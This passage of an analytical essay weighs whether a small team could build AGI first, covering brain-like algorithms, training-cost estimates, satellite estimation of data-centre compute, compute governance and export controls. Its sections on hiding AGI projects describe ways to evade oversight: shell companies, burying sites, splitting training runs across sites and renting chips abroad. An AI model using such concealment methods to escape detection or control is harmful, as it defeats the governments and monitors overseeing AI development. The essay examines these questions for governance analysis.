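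But the leaders could keep improving their systems after passing a fixed bar, and they would have two to six years to do so before the small team reached it. That delay hardly matters to someone who wants an AGI for medical research or for an attack on a defenseless target, but it matters a great deal if Yudkowsky was right that the first AGI could leave all the others behind. A small team using the leaders' methods could build the first AGI only if the leaders stopped short of the bar, because of a law or their own caution, until the last step became cheap.

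## Whether a different kind of algorithm would need only a small team

A small team could also be first by finding a method that the leading companies don't have. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to make future AI safe, gives the fullest current defense of this idea in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He expects language models will never become AGI and a method modeled on the brain will produce it. He thinks this method could train a human-level system from scratch on about one gaming graphics card.

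### The brain as proof of a better method

Byrnes sets a high bar for AGI, which should be able to found a company and build it to $1 billion a year in revenue without any human help. Groups of people can do this, so some algorithm can too. He believes language models never will, whatever developers add to them. He does not argue for this belief, and says events will probably settle it soon.

Byrnes's evidence for an alternative is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He regards it as a nearly uniform learning algorithm that starts from random connections and accounts for most of human intelligence. For readers who doubt this, he relies instead on Yudkowsky's argument from the size of the genome. He adds that people invented farming, computers and rockets all with the same brain design. He thinks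 the brain has a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that AI companies are using computing power and engineering to make up for not having one.

The brain proves that such an algorithm exists, but it may not be simple or very different from what developers already use. One commenter cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning has already uncovered many of the cortex's secrets. The commenter added that several newer network designs match the transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests they share a limit and most gains come from scale. Byrnes replied, in effect, that anyone who understood the cortex could build a working simulation of it, but the existing simulations are toys.

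He answers four objections to the idea of a much better method:

- **Somebody would have found it already.** Byrnes associates this objection with Christiano, and concedes that people rarely leave very profitable breakthroughs undiscovered for years. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He adds that the Riemann hypothesis had resisted mathematicians despite a million-dollar prize, and might still have an elegant proof.
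- **Language models will reach superintelligence first.** He simply disagrees.
- **It would be just another kind of machine learning.** He answers that kinds of machine learning can differ enormously in what they achieve with the same compute, as LSTMs and transformers do.
- **AI agents will discover it.** He expects language models to help researchers much as software libraries do, and is in any case more concerned with what happens after the discovery.

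The first objection is weaker than it looks, because the industry spends most of its money on language models and so tests few alternatives. But Byrnes himself says that people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the cortex, which suggests that the discovery would not be easy. His answer about AI agents is less convincing now. If Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis holds up, a language model helped solve the problem he had used as an example of a hard one.

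### What the training would cost

Byrnes guesses that the new method would need a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022. He assumes that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so his guess for the new method is about 2 × 10²² FLOP.

Byrnes's guess depends mainly on how much computing the brain does, which he estimated in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, and he estimates that they carry 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals a second. He allows one FLOP per signal. He also expects that programming the brain's method directly would take much less computing than simulating its cells. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers almost instantly, but would take far longer to do it by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. Byrnes therefore considers 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a very conservative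 upper bound. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, reaches 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

He gave a 75% chance that one PC with this card could run, at human speed, an AGI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. He assumed that people had known how to build such an AGI for about three years and had made it more efficient.

Training adds surprisingly little in his account. Raising a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about twenty times as much brain activity as a year of the engineer's work. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, those twenty years come to 6 × 10²² FLOP. Karnofsky had put the same ratio for language models at several hundred million.

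Byrnes's suggestion that training on a single graphics card might take many months is still optimistic, because even 2 × 10²² FLOP would take an RTX 4090 more than seven years at full speed. He must be counting on further savings, perhaps because an AGI could skip much of what a child spends time on. However, he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s for a couple of weeks. At full speed these would perform about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, which fits his estimate much better.

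### Is the brain already efficient?

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has worked on graphics chips and neural networks, doubts that anyone will suddenly find a vastly better method. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he disputes Yudkowsky's claim that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than physics requires. Cannell estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second on about ten watts. A millionfold improvement in energy efficiency would leave roughly one electronvolt per operation, which he thinks is too little for an ordinary circuit to work reliably. Computers that avoid erasing information could in theory use less, but he expects them to be huge or otherwise impractical.

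Cannell also argues that evolution explored the possible designs for hundreds of millions of years and reached similar solutions in separate lineages, which researchers have since rediscovered as neural networks. He compares the search to video games, where programmers such as John Carmack got nearly everything out of each new machine within a few years, but no programmer could make a modern game run on a 1970s Atari console.

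The energy argument barely weakens Byrnes's case, which requires an AGI only to match the brain's efficiency, not to beat it a millionfold. Cannell's estimate of training compute matters more. He starts from the same 10¹⁴ operations a second, but these are sparse, with only a few connections active at any moment. Graphics chips reach their top speed only when multiplying dense blocks of numbers, a point that a comment on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* also makes about the RTX 4090. Cannell therefore equates the brain with perhaps 10¹⁶ FLOP/s on a graphics chip. Over about 32 years of learning, that comes to 10²⁵ FLOP, and he gives a range of 10²⁴ to 10²⁶.

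The same method and prices as for the invented laboratory turn these estimates into rental costs:

| Estimate | Training compute | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, a thousandth of GPT-4 | 2 × 10²² FLOP | $46,000 |
| Twenty years at Byrnes's upper bound for the brain | 6 × 10²² FLOP | about $150,000 |
| Cannell, low | 10²⁴ FLOP | $2.3 million |
| Cannell, high | 10²⁶ FLOP | $230 million |

Cannell's low estimate is close to the couple of million dollars that Yudkowsky expected to pay in 2000. A start-up could afford that much, so the small-team view does not depend on Byrnes being right about a single card. But all four figures leave out the experiments that would have to come first.

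Memory may be a tighter limit than arithmetic. Byrnes first thought that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information. He raised his estimate to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books. That much would not fit even on the newer RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes. Cannell puts the brain's capacity at 10 terabytes and has argued that training an AGI would take about a thousand graphics chips, mainly for their memory.

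A 2026 essay, *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, also concludes that training would take at least a thousand times the computation the best consumer graphics card can provide. A twelve-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while a leading language model trains on tens of trillions of tokens. The essay argues that people who take this gap as a sign of a missing algorithm forget what the child already knows. In a 2018 experiment, players finished a simple video game in under two minutes, but needed over twenty when the researchers disguised its ladders, monsters and other objects. The brain is also very large, and larger networks learn more from the same data. Most known ways of learning from less data, such as practicing in an imagined world, use more computation per example.

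Byrnes answered that his estimate comes mainly from the brain's computing speed and much less from how little data it needs. He added that deafblind people are about as intelligent as anyone else, although they lack nearly all the sensory data that supposedly makes up for a child's small vocabulary. This is a good reply to the argument about data, but it does not refute the argument about size, which Byrnes concedes "hangs together", though he thinks it is wrong.

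### From unimpressive to superintelligent

Byrnes expects that going from the new method's first impressive result to superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027* estimates millions of person-years for the same step. Byrnes argues that language models became useful quickly by imitating human writing, but that imitation takes them only about as far as human knowledge. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did. By the time it could do intellectual work that language models can't, its designers would have solved most of the problems. They could then make it larger and faster and run many copies. Byrnes thinks this stage would take at most two years and might happen within a single training run.

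The 30 person-years exclude all the work before that point. Byrnes guesses that the new method is 5 to 25 years away, and he expects its designers to draw on some 100,000 neuroscience papers. In his account, a small team finishes work that whole fields have contributed to, much as in Bostrom's conditional prediction. He thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could use the method once it is known.

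A commenter named Ryan doubted that the last stage would be so short. He wrote that the core of a language model is also simple enough to explain in a 30-page guide, but developers still needed many years to get this far. He estimated from AlphaGo Zero's training that going from skilled human play at Go to strongly superhuman play would take 30 to 300 times as much compute. Another commenter argued that evolution works by small steps, each useful by itself, so the brain might combine about twenty separate inventions. A team could find a few of them, build a mediocre AGI, and then spend years looking for the others.

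Byrnes replied that a system without the missing parts would not look impressive either. Another reader supported him with the example of a steam engine, which may not run until somebody copies the last piece. But his answer follows partly from how he defines the starting point. A new system counts as impressive only when it does something that language models can't, so every improvement in language models moves the starting point closer to superintelligence. His forecast of 30 person-years may become more accurate for this reason alone, without the whole project getting smaller.

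### Tiny networks that solve puzzles

Nobody has built a brain-like AGI on a small scale, but very small networks have done well on ARC's puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few colored grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

In June 2025 Sapient, a Singapore laboratory, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). It has 27 million weights, and Sapient reported a score of 41% on ARC's original public test. One part of the network slowly updates a plan while another works out the details, and the network then goes over its answer repeatedly. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that HRM scored 32% on hidden puzzles. That run, including training, took a little over nine hours and cost $148.50. HRM scored only 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

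ARC Prize then changed one part of the system at a time to find out what produced the score:

- An ordinary transformer of the same size came within about five percentage points, so the plan-and-detail design contributed little.
- Letting the network revise its answer once added 13 points.
- Training on the examples from the 400 test puzzles alone, without the 560 other puzzles Sapient had used, still gave 31%.

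The last result suggests that HRM mostly learns the rule of each test puzzle from that puzzle's own examples and acquires little general skill. HRM also identifies each puzzle by a code, and it cannot attempt a puzzle whose code was missing from its training.

That October, *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified the idea. Its Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) is a single two-layer network with 7 million weights. It keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes. It updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the draft, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. TRM scored 45% on the original puzzles and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with less than 0.01% as many weights. Another program, CompressARC, trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve, yet solves about 20–34% of the original set, according to ARC Prize.

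Researchers have since produced many variants. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) cites more than ten papers on the approach, and *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) combines it with a newer alternative to the transformer. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that the computation needed to run these models is not as small as their few weights suggest. The network goes over each puzzle many times, and researchers usually have it solve many rotated or recolored versions and take a vote among the answers.

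These results support Byrnes to the extent that a single researcher with the right procedure beat models that had cost companies millions of dollars, on a test those companies cared about. But they are weak evidence about the cost of AGI. Cannell observed that the world of Go is so simple that a small network can capture it, and most of a brain would be wasted on it. ARC's grids are similar, because a solver needs almost no knowledge of the world. Running a company requires language and a great many facts, more than 7 million weights can store. Large models also did better on the ARC puzzles, as OpenAI's o3 had already shown, though at a far higher cost.

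### Companies looking for a new method

Several well-known researchers have started companies on the assumption that AGI needs new ideas. John Carmack, who programmed the games *Doom* and *Quake*, raised $20 million for Keen Technologies in 2022. He said that year that the code for AGI would probably run to tens of thousands of lines, and that one person could write it. François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded Ndea in 2025 to build systems that learn from very few examples, by combining neural networks with a search for short programs that explain the data. Yann LeCun's AMI Labs, which develops models that learn how the physical world behaves, raised about $1 billion in March 2026.

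If Carmack spent all $20 million on computing at the invented laboratory's prices, he could buy over 400 training runs of the size Byrnes expects, or eight at Cannell's low estimate. At the same prices, a billion dollars would pay for four runs at Cannell's high estimate. If LeCun's company builds the first AGI, it will have shown that a new method can work, but not that a small budget is enough.

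### Would a large laboratory get there first?

Ryan expected any new method to work first in an early, inefficient version on a very large cluster. He thought somebody with far more hardware would have a system that could automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also improve their existing products by combining the new method with language models. In either case, the companies with the most chips would be ahead.

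Byrnes replies that people do far more experiments on small clusters than on giant ones, so a start-up or a university group may well find the method first and would probably develop it on the machines it already had. He also thinks that a new method will attract little money or attention until it outperforms language models, so companies that sell them have little reason to pursue it.

Large companies have picked up outside ideas quickly before. During its 2024 contest, ARC Prize (2024) heard from several that had started internal projects on its puzzles, and at least seven well-funded start-ups changed their priorities to work on them. According to a comment on *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, reinforcement learning with checkable answers became central to training every frontier model within a year. TRM came from a Samsung laboratory, so even a discovery by one person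 may belong to a very large company.

Byrnes expects researchers to publish their early results, which would let the large laboratories read them as soon as anyone else. If training took little compute, those laboratories could also test more variants. The hypothetical laboratory's 20,000 chips could finish a run of 2 × 10²² FLOP in under an hour and test two dozen variants a day, while a team with ten chips would wait eleven weeks for each result. The small team could still win if it needed only a few more runs after the decisive idea and kept the idea secret until those runs were done.

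## Whether an AGI project can be kept secret

A team with ten chips could easily hide its work, because ten H100s and their servers draw only about 13 kilowatts, as much as six or seven electric kettles. Yudkowsky's plan to rent a supercomputer quietly and Bostrom's doubts about detection both assumed a project that leaves little physical trace, which isn't true of one that fills a gigawatt data center.

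The managers of an AGI project might want to hide that it exists, where its hardware is, what the hardware is running, or how capable the resulting system is. Neighbors, utilities and satellites can reveal a huge construction site, but not which model a company is training there or how well it works.

### From cooling fans to chips

Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which has to leave the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers use the cooling equipment to estimate the number of chips inside.

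Epoch's researchers usually start their search for a data center with an announcement, a news report or a rumor, which may name only a county. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images for a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they looked like an Amazon site in Indiana. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are sharp enough to show when crews clear land and put up buildings. Epoch buys commercial images for finer detail. The researchers rule out warehouses and factories by looking for cooling units outside the buildings, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation.

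Permits and utility filings give details that pictures can't show, such as how many more buildings are planned. Most backup generators burn diesel, so the owner needs an air quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Their total capacity is often close to the site's peak power demand, but at the largest AI sites it is increasingly often much lower, so Epoch checks it against other evidence.

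Next, the researchers count the cooling units and the fans on each one. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch worked out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. Two formulas do the rest:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

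IT power is the power used by the computing hardware. The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies, and the other two overheads allow for the memory, ordinary processors and networking around the AI chips.

Suppose a site has 60 cooling units that can each remove 4 megawatts of heat, and the cooling overhead is 1.2. Its IT power is then 200 megawatts. If it uses the chips in Nvidia's GB200 racks, each chip draws about 1.2 kilowatts, and the other hardware raises the power needed per chip by a factor of 1.74. The site therefore has room for about 96,000 chips, which would have the computing power of about 240,000 H100s.

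The pictures do not show which chips are inside. Epoch sometimes learns this from the company, but more often infers it from estimates of which chips the owner had recently bought. If the invented site held actual H100s, its 200 megawatts would support only about 140,000 of them, so a wrong guess about the chips can cause as large an error as miscounting the fans.

### How far to trust the estimates

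In theory, a cooling unit's true capacity could be twice or half what Epoch's model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. The errors have been much smaller where Epoch could check. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The cooling water flow listed in a permit converts to about 212 megawatts. At other sites, the model's predictions fell between 77% and 118% of a reference value, such as an estimate based on the number of chips.

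Epoch used the reference data to tune the model, so these checks make it look somewhat more accurate than it is. Epoch's wider margin, a factor of 1.4 either way, is safer to use. It gives a range of 143 to 280 megawatts for the invented site.

Larger errors can occur when researchers misidentify the equipment. For Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the model first gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch later learned that it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, although a single building can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch therefore combines sources where it can. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, it had six estimates, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147.

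### What the 15% figure means

Epoch's map of data centers, launched in November 2025, covered about 15% of the world's AI compute, leaving about 85% unmapped. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports that the 13 American sites on the map held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, out of some 15 million that manufacturers had delivered. Journalists disagreed about the 15% figure when the map launched. Jacobs, in *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center*, wrongly gave it as the share held by data centers too obscure for Epoch to find.

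Coverage has since tripled. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page gives 44% across 86 sites on 16 September 2026, and a very rough estimate for 3 December was 46%.

Most of the missing half is probably not secret. Epoch mainly looks for large sites that opened in 2024 or later, and its coverage is best in the United States. It acknowledges that data centers smaller than 100 megawatts could together provide a significant amount of compute. Public information about the industry is also generally poor. The newsletter Slow Boring could not find out whether developers were proposing more data centers than before, and concluded that nobody was really sure how fast construction was going.

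Other people may be able to see more. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images to track data centers, but sells its model to companies. Intelligence agencies presumably have better images than either.

### Tracing owners and checking claims

Permits can also link a site to a company that has not announced it. In January 2026 Texas issued an air permit for GW Ranch, a planned power plant in Pecos County with 35 gas turbines and a capacity of up to 7.65 gigawatts. In early August Amazon applied to the state to construct three data center buildings. Cleanview, a company that tracks such projects, searched satellite images and found that crews had begun clearing land at the site described in the plant's air permit. Amazon confirmed that it had acquired the site,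 according to Cleanview's *Scoop*. Cleanview later wrote that the search took a few hours, though it relied on a database that had taken two and a half years to build.

The plant will not be connected to the Texas grid at first. A company that generates its own power can avoid the usual request to a utility, but burning gas on this scale requires an air permit, and in this case the permit revealed the location.

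Satellite images can also show that a project is less advanced than its owner claims. Fermi America raised $746 million in October 2025 to build an 11-gigawatt campus near Amarillo, Texas. In April 2026, Fermi said on its website that the initial phase of construction was complete. Cleanview's *The World's Largest Planned Data Center Is Running Into Trouble* (2026) compared monthly images and found that Fermi had not begun its first building. Six months into construction at Abilene, by contrast, OpenAI's partner Crusoe had finished one building shell and was putting the roof on a second.

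Bare ground after six months is weak evidence by itself that a project has stalled, since Cleanview also found no walls after seven months at Project Jupiter, a site in New Mexico for OpenAI. But Fermi also lacked a tenant, and it told regulators that it no longer expected to bring 1.1 gigawatts online by the end of 2026, as Axios' *Trump-branded AI data center megaproject stalls, CEO departs* (2026) reports.

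Al Jazeera used images from the satellite company Planet Labs to measure Hyperion, the data center Meta is building in Louisiana. By July 2026, buildings, roads and construction yards covered about 12.6 square kilometers, nearly the area of Beverly Hills. Meta plans less than one square kilometer of floor space, so the area of disturbed land is a poor guide to how many chips the site will hold. Some of the project's finances have been easier to hide. Consumer advocates complained that nondisclosure agreements concealed how much Meta would pay for power and who would bear the risk if it left early.

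### Hiding behind another name

On 30 October 2026, Tombstone Resources LLC applied to build a data center campus in Cochise County, Arizona. A Houston lobbyist had set up the company in Wyoming that year, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Elon Musk picks a big name for massive AI data center*. On 3 November, KJZZ's *Largest data center proposal in Arizona heads to Cochise County* (2026) described the campus's nine buildings on about 750 acres, its planned demand of 6 gigawatts and the two utilities that would supply it, but named no developer except Tombstone.

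SpaceX identified itself the next day, at a town meeting that nearly 300 people attended (Arizona Daily Star's *SpaceX proposes massive data center in southern Arizona*). Its representative said that putting SpaceX's name on the application "draws attention" from outside the county, according to a local television report cited in Teslarati's *SpaceX hid behind another name in the Arizona desert*. Neighbors had received a letter from Tombstone in mid-October, so the false name hid SpaceX's involvement for about three weeks after they first heard of the project, though it never hid the site.

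### State and underground sites

A government does not have to publish permits for its own data centers, and in many countries no permits are public. Outsiders can still estimate a site's size from satellite images. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page puts Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia at 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch judged one building there to be in operation partly because some fans appeared as colored smears in the image (Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer*). Satellites often record different colors at slightly different moments, so a moving blade appears in a different place in each color.

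Plans can also leak before there is anything to photograph. DeepSeek is reportedly planning a data center of roughly one gigawatt in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, but has not announced it. The reports rely on people familiar with the project, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

Putting a data center underground would hide the buildings but not the heat. Iran built its Fordow uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain, and the public learned of it only in September 2009, when Western leaders disclosed what their intelligence agencies had found. But Fordow had room for only about 3,000 centrifuges, which use little power. A gigawatt data center has to get rid of a gigawatt of heat, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that the cooling equipment needs access to the open air.

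The operator could release hot water into a river instead, but infrared cameras might detect it. The site would also need a power station or transmission lines large enough for a city. By Epoch's figures, one gigawatt is about 3% of Britain's average electricity generation, so the people who run the grid would know. A site of twenty or thirty megawatts would be much easier to bury.

A government could avoid most of these problems by taking over space in an existing data center. Epoch expected AI data centers in the United States to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. A secret project using one gigawatt would take up 3–5% of that and require no new buildings. The government might have to use private machines anyway. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that private AI supercomputers have outpaced those of governments and universities.

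### Spreading a training run over several places

A developer can also divide one training run among several data centers. Each site holds a copy of the model and trains it on different text. The sites then exchange and combine their changes to the weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, each set of changes is about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Sending that much after every training step, which takes a few seconds, requires very fast connections.

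Large companies have such connections. Google trained Gemini Ultra in more than one data center in 2023, and OpenAI has said that it did the same with GPT-4.5. Researchers have also found ways to share changes less often. In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind trained small language models that shared changes only about every 500 steps, with little or no loss of quality. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on machines on three continents, using roughly 6 × 10²² FLOP. That is about 1/350 of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, so it does not show that a group without its own network could train a frontier model this way.

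The leading developers may have enough space to keep each training run at a single site. In late 2025, Epoch estimated that Grok 4 had trained on about 100,000 H100-equivalents. If that number grew fivefold a year, the largest run two years later would need 2.5 million, and Microsoft's planned Fairwater site would have room for twice as many. Splitting a run across sites adds points of failure, and every site needs its own approvals, but it lets a developer use spare power in several places. Epoch's best guess was that most large runs would stay at one site for the next two years, but it called this far from clear.

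Splitting a gigawatt project across ten sites would make each site small enough to escape Epoch's map fairly easily, but the project would still need the same number of chips. Researchers can estimate who owns the chips without finding the buildings. Epoch AI calculates in *Hyperscalers control most compute* that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The few companies that make the chips would notice a new buyer ordering enough for a gigawatt project.

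### What the machines are running

Nobody can tell from a satellite picture whether a data center is being used to train a model or serve customers, because both uses run on the same chips, which give off heat in either case. Epoch's definition of an AI data center covers both uses, along with experiments (Epoch AI's *Data centers*).

Outside observers can even be uncertain about who is using a data center. SpaceX's Colossus 1 began as a machine for training Grok, but Anthropic now leases it to train Claude, according to KJZZ's *Planned mega data center in Cochise County revealed as SpaceX's Colossus 3* (2026). Such a change of tenant need not change anything on the roof. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* page lists Google DeepMind as the site's user but marks the entry "speculative". The November table at AIAIAI.FYI lists OpenAI as a "likely" user of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, and lists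 no user for a 473-megawatt site in Malaysia run by a company called DayOne.

An electricity supplier might be able to tell whether a data center is training a model or serving customers. In a large training run, thousands of chips start and stop together. Meta reported that this made power use jump by tens of megawatts while it was training Llama 3. Power use from serving customers is more likely to follow the time of day. The two would be harder to distinguish at a site that did both or used batteries to smooth its demand.

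A disclosure about the hardware used to train a model can omit important details. DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model on 24 April 2026, and Reuters later reported that Huawei's chips were used for some of the training. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* points out that Huawei's statement did not specify which stage. Pretraining a whole model on Chinese chips would be a far greater achievement than using them for a short final stage.

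### Models that outsiders have not seen

A developer can hide a finished model's capability more easily than a building, because the model is a file. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about seven months testing and preparing it before announcing it in March 2023. A few partners had access during that time, but most people did not know how good it was.

On 19 July 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on the problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. They said the company would not release a model with this level of mathematical ability for several months. Outsiders could read the model's proofs but could not test it on anything else.

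Anthropic kept a model secret for a shorter time in 2026. Its staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in late February. A month later, *Fortune* reported that the company had left a draft announcement of the model publicly accessible online, and Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model with a few customers. Anthropic officially announced the model on 7 April but allowed only selected organizations to use it, mainly to find security flaws in software. Most researchers therefore still had to rely on the company's account of the model's abilities.

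Methods can stay secret after a model is on sale. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without publishing the training method, and hid most of the model's reasoning from users. But competitors learned from the product that such a model was possible, and in January 2025 DeepSeek published a method that gave comparable results. OpenAI may have used a different method, but its secrecy had given it a lead of only about four months.

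A company has to show its models to customers and investors to pay for the next ones, which limits how much it can keep secret. A government project could hide its best system for as long as its staff stayed silent. The known cases of secret projects are a biased sample, because they include only secrets that eventually came out.

Whether a few weeks or months of secrecy would be enough depends on how fast the system can improve. Anthropic's six weeks would have been more than enough if Yudkowsky was right that a seed AI would need only days to pass the human level. But if progress depends on thousands of separate improvements, as Hanson argued, a project would have to hide its results for years to get far ahead of everyone else.

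### The Manhattan Project as a precedent

The Manhattan Project is the usual example of a huge project that stayed secret. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944 and built new towns in Tennessee, Washington and New Mexico. Most workers at Oak Ridge did not know what they were making. In 1943 the government asked newspapers and radio stations not to mention atomic energy. Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating waste in war spending, asked about the plant at Hanford, but the secretary of war persuaded him to drop the inquiry. Truman learned what the plant was for only after he became president in April 1945.

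People near Oak Ridge could easily see the factories, so the Manhattan Project's main secret was their purpose. The project kept that secret from the public and most of Congress, but not from the Soviet Union. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, later gave Soviet intelligence a description of the bomb's design.

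Epoch AI considers the Manhattan Project a somewhat inapt comparison for AI, because a project of this scale is now much harder to hide. It says that thousands of people from many organizations help build each site, and that vetting them all is difficult. This argument is weak because the Manhattan Project employed many more people. Epoch's other argument, that satellites can photograph the cooling equipment, is stronger, because the first successful American spy satellite flew only in 1960, and today any newspaper can buy pictures from a commercial one.

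The money would also be harder to hide. Congress approved the Manhattan Project's budget without most members knowing its purpose, while Anthropic has had to describe its computing contracts to potential shareholders. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* uses the Manhattan Project's peak spending as a share of the economy as its benchmark. A government that spent the same share on data centers would have to hide about three new one-gigawatt sites a year.

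Evidence of success is the only thing that is easier to conceal now than it was during the Manhattan Project. The first atomic test, on 16 July 1945, lit up the sky across much of New Mexico, and the army told reporters that an ammunition store had exploded. That story held for three weeks, until the United States bombed Hiroshima. A company that finished training an AGI would not need a cover story, because its data center would look the same from outside as it had the day before.

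## Governing AI through computing power

To control an AGI project, a government has to control something the project needs. Ideas spread through papers and conversation, researchers can move abroad, and anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them. Advanced chips are much harder to obtain. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that this makes compute an especially good place to intervene, though they did not think it would help against every risk.

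### Four properties of compute

The argument for governing AI through computing power rests on four properties of AI chips and their supply. Large amounts of compute are detectable, because thousands of chips need a big building and a lot of power. Chips are excludable, meaning whoever has one can keep others from using it. They are quantifiable, since an inspector can count them and look up their speed. Their supply chain is highly concentrated. In 2024 the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan made most of those chips, and Nvidia designed over 90% of the graphics chips in data centers.

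Sastry and colleagues rated the other ingredients of AI, and the finished model, in the same way:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentration of supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

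The ratings are judgments, but they have some historical support. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, a method of encryption. AI chips are also easy to single out. AI chips for data centers were fewer than one in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2022, so a rule about them need not affect laptops.

A government could use its control over chips to learn who is training large models, to steer computing power toward work it favors, or to stop a project that breaks the rules. Sastry and colleagues also expected governments to regulate the use of finished models, but thought this would not be enough, because running one copy takes so little hardware that nobody could find every copy.

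The largest sites are still detectable, though seeing their cooling fans doesn't show what the chips are doing, and a few dozen chips are easy to hide. Chip supply is still concentrated, but less so than in 2024. Anthropic alone uses chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, so Nvidia dominates chip design less than it did, but all four chip designers still depend on TSMC to make their most advanced chips. Huawei, which US rules cut off from TSMC, uses Chinese factories. Sastry and colleagues had warned that denying China chips would give it a stronger reason to build its own supply chain, and DeepSeek is now reportedly planning to fill a gigawatt data center with Huawei chips.

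### Keeping chips from China

US export controls are the clearest test of whether a government can exclude anyone from computing power. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it still bans sales of the best ones. In January 2026 it relaxed its policy on chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200. Officials used to presume they would deny a license for such chips and now decide case by case, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). The exporter must show that American customers have enough supply and must have the chips tested in the United States. The day after the Commerce Department released the rule, President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on advanced chips that pass through the country to customers elsewhere.

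These controls depended mainly on where a chip went and who owned it, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Malaysia or Singapore and use them over the internet. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that rented capacity abroad could make up a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later (reported in Singh 2026, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November that four leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group, had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips despite the ban on exporting them to China.

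On 16 November the Commerce Department extended the controls to rented computing. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data center now needs a license if they know the data center will give a company based in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Total processing performance is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s and reports that operators who already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a license.

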